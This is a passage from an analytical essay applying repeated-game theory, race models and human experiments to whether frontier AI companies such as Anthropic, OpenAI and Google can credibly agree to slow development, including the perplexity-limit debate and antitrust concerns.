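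Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. It had made that commitment in 2023, though by October 2024 it allowed itself the exception for careless rivals. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

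Axelrod's warning against unconditional cooperation gives Kaplan some support, although the old promise was already conditional. Chris Painter of METR saw a danger in the change, because without firm thresholds risk could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The condition about leading the race is a poor substitute for reciprocity. If every developer adopted it, at most one would have a reason to pause, and in a close race perhaps none would, because each could believe that a rival was level or ahead. TIT FOR TAT cooperates on the first move, but developers that all wait for someone else to slow down may never do so unless they agree to slow down together.

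### Agreeing to slow down

Amodei proposed such an agreement on 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for companies across the industry to slow their advances and strengthen safety. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk publicly agreed the same day. Musk spoke for SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models.

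On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their systems may become and be required to show adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This resembles a staged agreement, except that developers would reach the next stage by making progress on safety. A developer would still need to know whether its rivals had stopped at the same limit.

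Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observed that they named no outside verifier for their proposal. Without one, rivals cannot tell whether a pause sets a company back or is just a gap it would have had between training runs anyway, so they have little reason to pause in return.

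OpenAI's proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next fragment of text, so a lower score is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The logarithm of the score, called the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely fragments to about 2.1.

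Kaplan replied on 4 December with two objections that bear on recognising defection. Each company tests on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. Two identical models could receive different losses because one company's code is more repetitive. The tests might then show an honest developer over the limit and a cheat within it.

The other objection is that a company could obey a limit on pretraining and keep racing by other means, for example by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, a later phase in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. Kaplan thought that approach might be more dangerous. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The whole difference arose after pretraining, so the proposed measure does not capture it.

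Axelrod found that cooperation can survive some errors of this kind. When he reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misread each move, defections increased, but TIT FOR TAT still won. Those errors were random, whereas a developer that shifts its effort into reinforcement learning creates the error on purpose and can repeat it at every release.

A neutral organisation could make the scores comparable by running one secret test on every company's models. It would also have to test the finished models, because the pretraining score doesn't reflect later changes. Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies to examine the training itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), supported perplexity as one good measure of the several needed.

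The exchange over the yardstick is the clearest case of reciprocity between the companies so far. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors where it stood, but OpenAI took that small, visible risk. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Both companies gave up information, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

### When cooperation looks like collusion

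Repeated dealings can also sustain a cartel, so Axelrod advised antitrust authorities to focus less on secret meetings and more on the conditions that let firms cooperate without them. He was concerned about aircraft makers that specialised in planes for either the Air Force or the Navy and so kept meeting the same rival in the final round of military competitions. He proposed making such pairs meet less often, which shortens the shadow of the future. A regulator who followed this advice would scrutinise six AI companies that had promised the president that they would meet regularly.

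Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they endorsed Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would reduce what customers get for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They object that the companies chose "collective restraint" over "individual accountability". As Huamani reported, they do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

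Under that distinction, a careful developer can lawfully slow down alone but risks the sucker's payoff. An agreement with its rivals would protect it from that risk but expose it to a lawsuit. American law does not generally forbid a company from watching a rival's conduct and matching it, so reciprocity without an agreement might be safer in court. But it would work badly here, because companies that are not allowed to discuss what counts as slowing down are likely to misread one another.

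Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

The argument for a legal safe harbour is that companies may avoid useful cooperation for fear of an antitrust case, even one they would win. Felstead (2025) made this point in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The forms of cooperation he considered include testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and pausing when a model crosses an agreed threshold. These do not all need the same protection, because sharing an incident report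 takes nothing from customers, while an agreed pause looks much like the restriction of output that antitrust law exists to prevent.

Felstead suggested official guidance and laws modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing. Under one such American law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if they later lose an antitrust case. In Axelrod's terms, the lower damages raise the payoff from cooperating (R), but courts can still punish a cartel.

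Protection from lawsuits would not settle who gets to join. Large developers can spread the cost of auditors and oversight committees over billions of dollars in revenue, but the same requirements could ruin a start-up. In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the rules private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

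This kind of secrecy weakens both competition and an agreement. A newcomer cannot follow rules it has not seen, and rivals cannot tell whether anyone else is following them. Newcomers left out of the agreement can still compete, and a developer that has promised nothing can gain the most when everyone else slows down.

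## Does repetition change the incentives? Models and experiments

### When retaliation has no force

Reciprocity deters only a party that would dislike being treated the same way. In Deadlock, both sides prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so a developer can't deter its rival from racing by threatening to race too, however many rounds they play. Fearon cites the political scientist Kenneth Oye's advice to consider whether a puzzling conflict is Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a shared interest. Parties in Deadlock will cooperate only if their payoffs change. Two developers who think accidents are rare may both prefer a race, but a serious accident could lower what each expects to gain from racing and leave them in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

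Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation when one defection may end the contest, as some German leaders hoped in 1914. Fearon's example is civil war, in which a faction that seizes the state can destroy its opponents.

Suppose that, with Axelrod's payoffs, one defection has some chance of permanently knocking out the rival, and that the winner then earns 5 points in every round. If the rival survives, it defects forever. Defecting then pays if the chance of a knockout is above 1 − 1/(2w). This threshold is 25 percent at w = 2/3 and 44 percent at w = 0.9. It stays below 50 percent however close w comes to 1, so a better-than-even chance of a knockout makes defecting pay even for very patient players.

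Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled how the distance to such a victory affects reciprocity. Two teams race through rounds of development towards a prize of 10,000 points. In each round they also share a market worth 4 points. A careful team gives up 1 point a round for safety. A careless team moves 1.5 times as fast and takes a larger share of the market, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and some play TIT FOR TAT. Teams tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more.

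When the prize is 100 rounds away, it is worth 100 points a round and the market hardly matters. Once the chance of a setback exceeds 33 percent, teams do better if all are careful than if all are careless. But imitation favours careful teams only above 78 percent, because a careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off.

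Adding reciprocators does not change either figure. A reciprocator starts with one careful round, which leaves it half a step behind a careless rival. It then retaliates by copying the rival's speed. This reduces the rival's market share, but the reciprocator stays half a step behind until the rival wins the prize.

When the prize is a million rounds away, it is worth only a hundredth of a point per round, and reciprocity begins to matter. If nobody outside the race can detect carelessness, the model's formulas favour always-careful teams over careless ones only when the chance of a setback exceeds about 64 percent. For reciprocators, the threshold is about 25 percent. This comparison overstates the advantage of reciprocity because the payoff table omits reciprocators' risk of a setback when they copy a careless move. Including that risk raises their threshold to about 50 percent.

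Han and colleagues also found that adding teams widens the range of risks at which individual and collective interests conflict. When the prize is close, a single careless team can win the race against any number of reciprocators.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

Developers may never reach a finish line. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled a race without one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If it moves above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

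A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β. In the main example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. They can either pace, developing at speed 0.5, or race, developing at speed 1.

If both firms race, each firm's capability grows faster by 0.5. Its profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, since its rival's progress cancels half the benefit. This is the lower cutoff, (1−g)(α−β). If the risk of disaster is below it, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game is Deadlock again. Either firm can secure at least the payoff from both racing by racing alone, so no agreement to pace forever can hold.

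If the rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth, because it loses its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. This is the upper cutoff, (1−g)α. When the danger exceeds this cutoff, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival does not, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable, though pacing still is. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.

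Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would lower the payoff from racing from the threshold by as much as the actual risk does. In their example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Firms that start level earn 0.4 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both prefer pacing together, but neither can bring that about alone.

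Suppose one firm is at the threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader races at once, it earns 0.3448. If it slows until the rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, and then races, it earns 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less. But if the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the same slowdown would earn the leader about 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

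The firms can help settle that expectation by each threatening to race forever if either one ever stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together at every later point. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races, but it allows no return to pacing after a breach, much like the equally unforgiving strategy that finished 52nd in Axelrod's second tournament.

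Whether the leader slows down also depends on where it starts. If it is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. The 2026 proposals to pace development may therefore be harder to sustain the longer companies take to agree on them.

### When patience helps

In Axelrod's game, patience matters because a defector gains first and suffers retaliation later. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience does not change the cutoffs in their model if the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. In that case, racing brings extra growth and extra danger at the same time and in fixed proportion, so patient and impatient firms weigh them the same way.

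If the risk grows as the leader pulls further ahead of safety, the worst danger comes late, and patient firms give it more weight. This happens in their worked example, where the risk rises in a straight line. Changing only the discount rate gives these results:

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (more patient) | 1.12 | Pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
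| 7 (less patient) | 0.47 | Racing |

The middle row comes from Fudenberg and Koh, and the others use the same formula. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 in every row. A longer shadow of the future can therefore move two firms from certainly racing to certainly pacing, as long as they believe the danger will keep growing.

Faster safety research also favours pacing. With a constant risk of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

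Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead in the race that follows. With a constant disaster risk of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. By the end of a lag that long, the secret lead is worth about 84 percent more profit than the firm would have earned by pacing. The longest lag that pacing can survive shrinks as the risk falls, to only about 0.09 at a risk of 0.6.

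Patience matters again even if the risk is constant, because a cheater gains before the rival retaliates. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.98. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag. Their calculation assumes that a model creates no danger until its developer deploys it, so it leaves out accidents during development and internal use.

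More transparency is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei agreed. The paper studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to notice its restraint in time.

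The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each thinks its rival is too likely to be reckless, both race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can then make an early stop less likely, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Detection has to become even faster before stopping at once is stable again. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore leave each firm waiting for the other to stop.

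### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Everyone played at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

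Unsafe play also earned more points in every round. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each, and two safe players earned 1 each. When an unsafe player faced a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

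The rounds alone form a Deadlock, but the setback can turn the whole race into a dilemma. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The game's design may help explain why the higher maximum risk didn't have the predicted effect. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe round in nine is enough to win the prize. This strategy is worth about 103 points at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 99 at 90 percent, so the higher maximum barely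 reduces the temptation to take one risk.

The evidence on reciprocity comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. In the preregistered model, they were only about 1.3 times as high, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That model gives each pair its own baseline, which may absorb reciprocity that began early and persisted.

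Players who were behind also tended to play unsafe more often, but this pattern was less consistent. In one regression, when both players had just been safe, each further step ahead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but the effect was not statistically significant in a version that left out each player's first choice. Players who had just been unsafe were no less likely to choose unsafe play when they were ahead.

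These results suggest that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, a kind of reciprocity that can start a race. They do not show whether a longer future makes people more careful, because the game had the same 20 percent chance of ending for every group. A test would have to vary that chance. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did, but it kept the same ending rule. The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

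### When a longer future makes agreement harder

Most of these models leave out the bargaining over terms, which Fearon expects to be harder when the parties think a deal will last. He treats this bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both states suffer from the lack of an agreement until one gives in.

In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree, and they agree within the first year about 63 percent of the time. If they are more patient and discount the future by only 5 percent a year, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of agreement within a year falls to about 39 percent, but the agreement could also survive twice as long a delay in detecting a breach.

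The parties to an AI agreement would have many terms to hold out over. A leading developer might want a limit that preserves its lead, while a rival might want one high enough to let it catch up. Both can keep racing while they hold out.

Fearon also expects states to bargain seriously only when they think they could enforce the result. Otherwise they may sign vague agreements for political purposes. The AI summit declarations fit that description, so how easily governments signed them is weak evidence of how hard a binding agreement would be to negotiate.

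A war of attrition can be hard to distinguish from Deadlock. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon reads the same history as a war of attrition. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. An American government that insists on keeping its lead in AI could be in either position. If it is holding out, it might agree to better terms, but in Deadlock it would not agree to any.

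Defenders of repetition can answer that higher costs of delay shorten the wait for a deal. In Fearon's example, doubling those costs halves the wait, so governments that fear disaster while they negotiate have a reason to settle. States also hold out less when they expect to cooperate for only a limited time. This favours short, renewable agreements, although states may still fight over terms that will set a precedent. Fearon himself thinks lasting institutions can help by supplying precedents for compromise and making it embarrassing to cause a breakdown. In talks among many states, a state also has less reason to hold out if the others might agree without it. Fearon's result is clearest when only two deals are possible, and bargaining theory gives no single answer when the parties can split the difference.

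A coming shift in power creates a different problem. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had students bargain over a resource they could divide again each period. One player proposed a division, and the other could accept it or force a lottery for permanent control, which took 0.2 points from each player. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent in every later one, so the responder began with an advantage that it knew would disappear.

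If the game has a 70 percent chance of continuing after each period, the responder can expect about 2.13 points from fighting at once, but only 1.56 from accepting the entire resource in the first period and the weak offers that follow. The proposer cannot prevent the fight, because it has no way to promise that it will be generous once it is strong. If the chance of continuing is 30 percent, the responder can expect 0.8 points from fighting and about 1.07 from accepting the entire resource first and the weak offers later, so the proposer can make an offer that the responder will accept.

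Tingley tested each condition with 36 people. In the second run of the experiment, participants rejected 63 percent of first-period offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not, a difference that was only suggestive (p = 0.08). Among offers of at least half the resource, they rejected 61 and 45 percent, a statistically significant difference. The first run showed almost no overall difference, so people seem to have learned the logic by playing. They also fought far more often than the theory predicts when the game was unlikely to continue.

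A country or AI company that expects a rival to overtake it may act while it still can, for example by sabotaging the rival's data centres. Caring more about the future would strengthen that temptation. Repetition may still restrain AI rivals, because most of them expect to face each other again after a dispute, whereas Tingley's lottery ends the bargaining for good. This argument is weaker if a single attack could cripple the other side's AI programme.

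Tingley points to research on remedies, including bargaining over the distribution of power and using multilateral institutions. An agreement to pace AI could help by limiting how far the balance of power shifts. In the 70 percent version of the game, peace becomes possible if the rising side's later chance of winning stays below about 45 percent instead of reaching 70. The declining side would still need a reason to believe the limit would hold.
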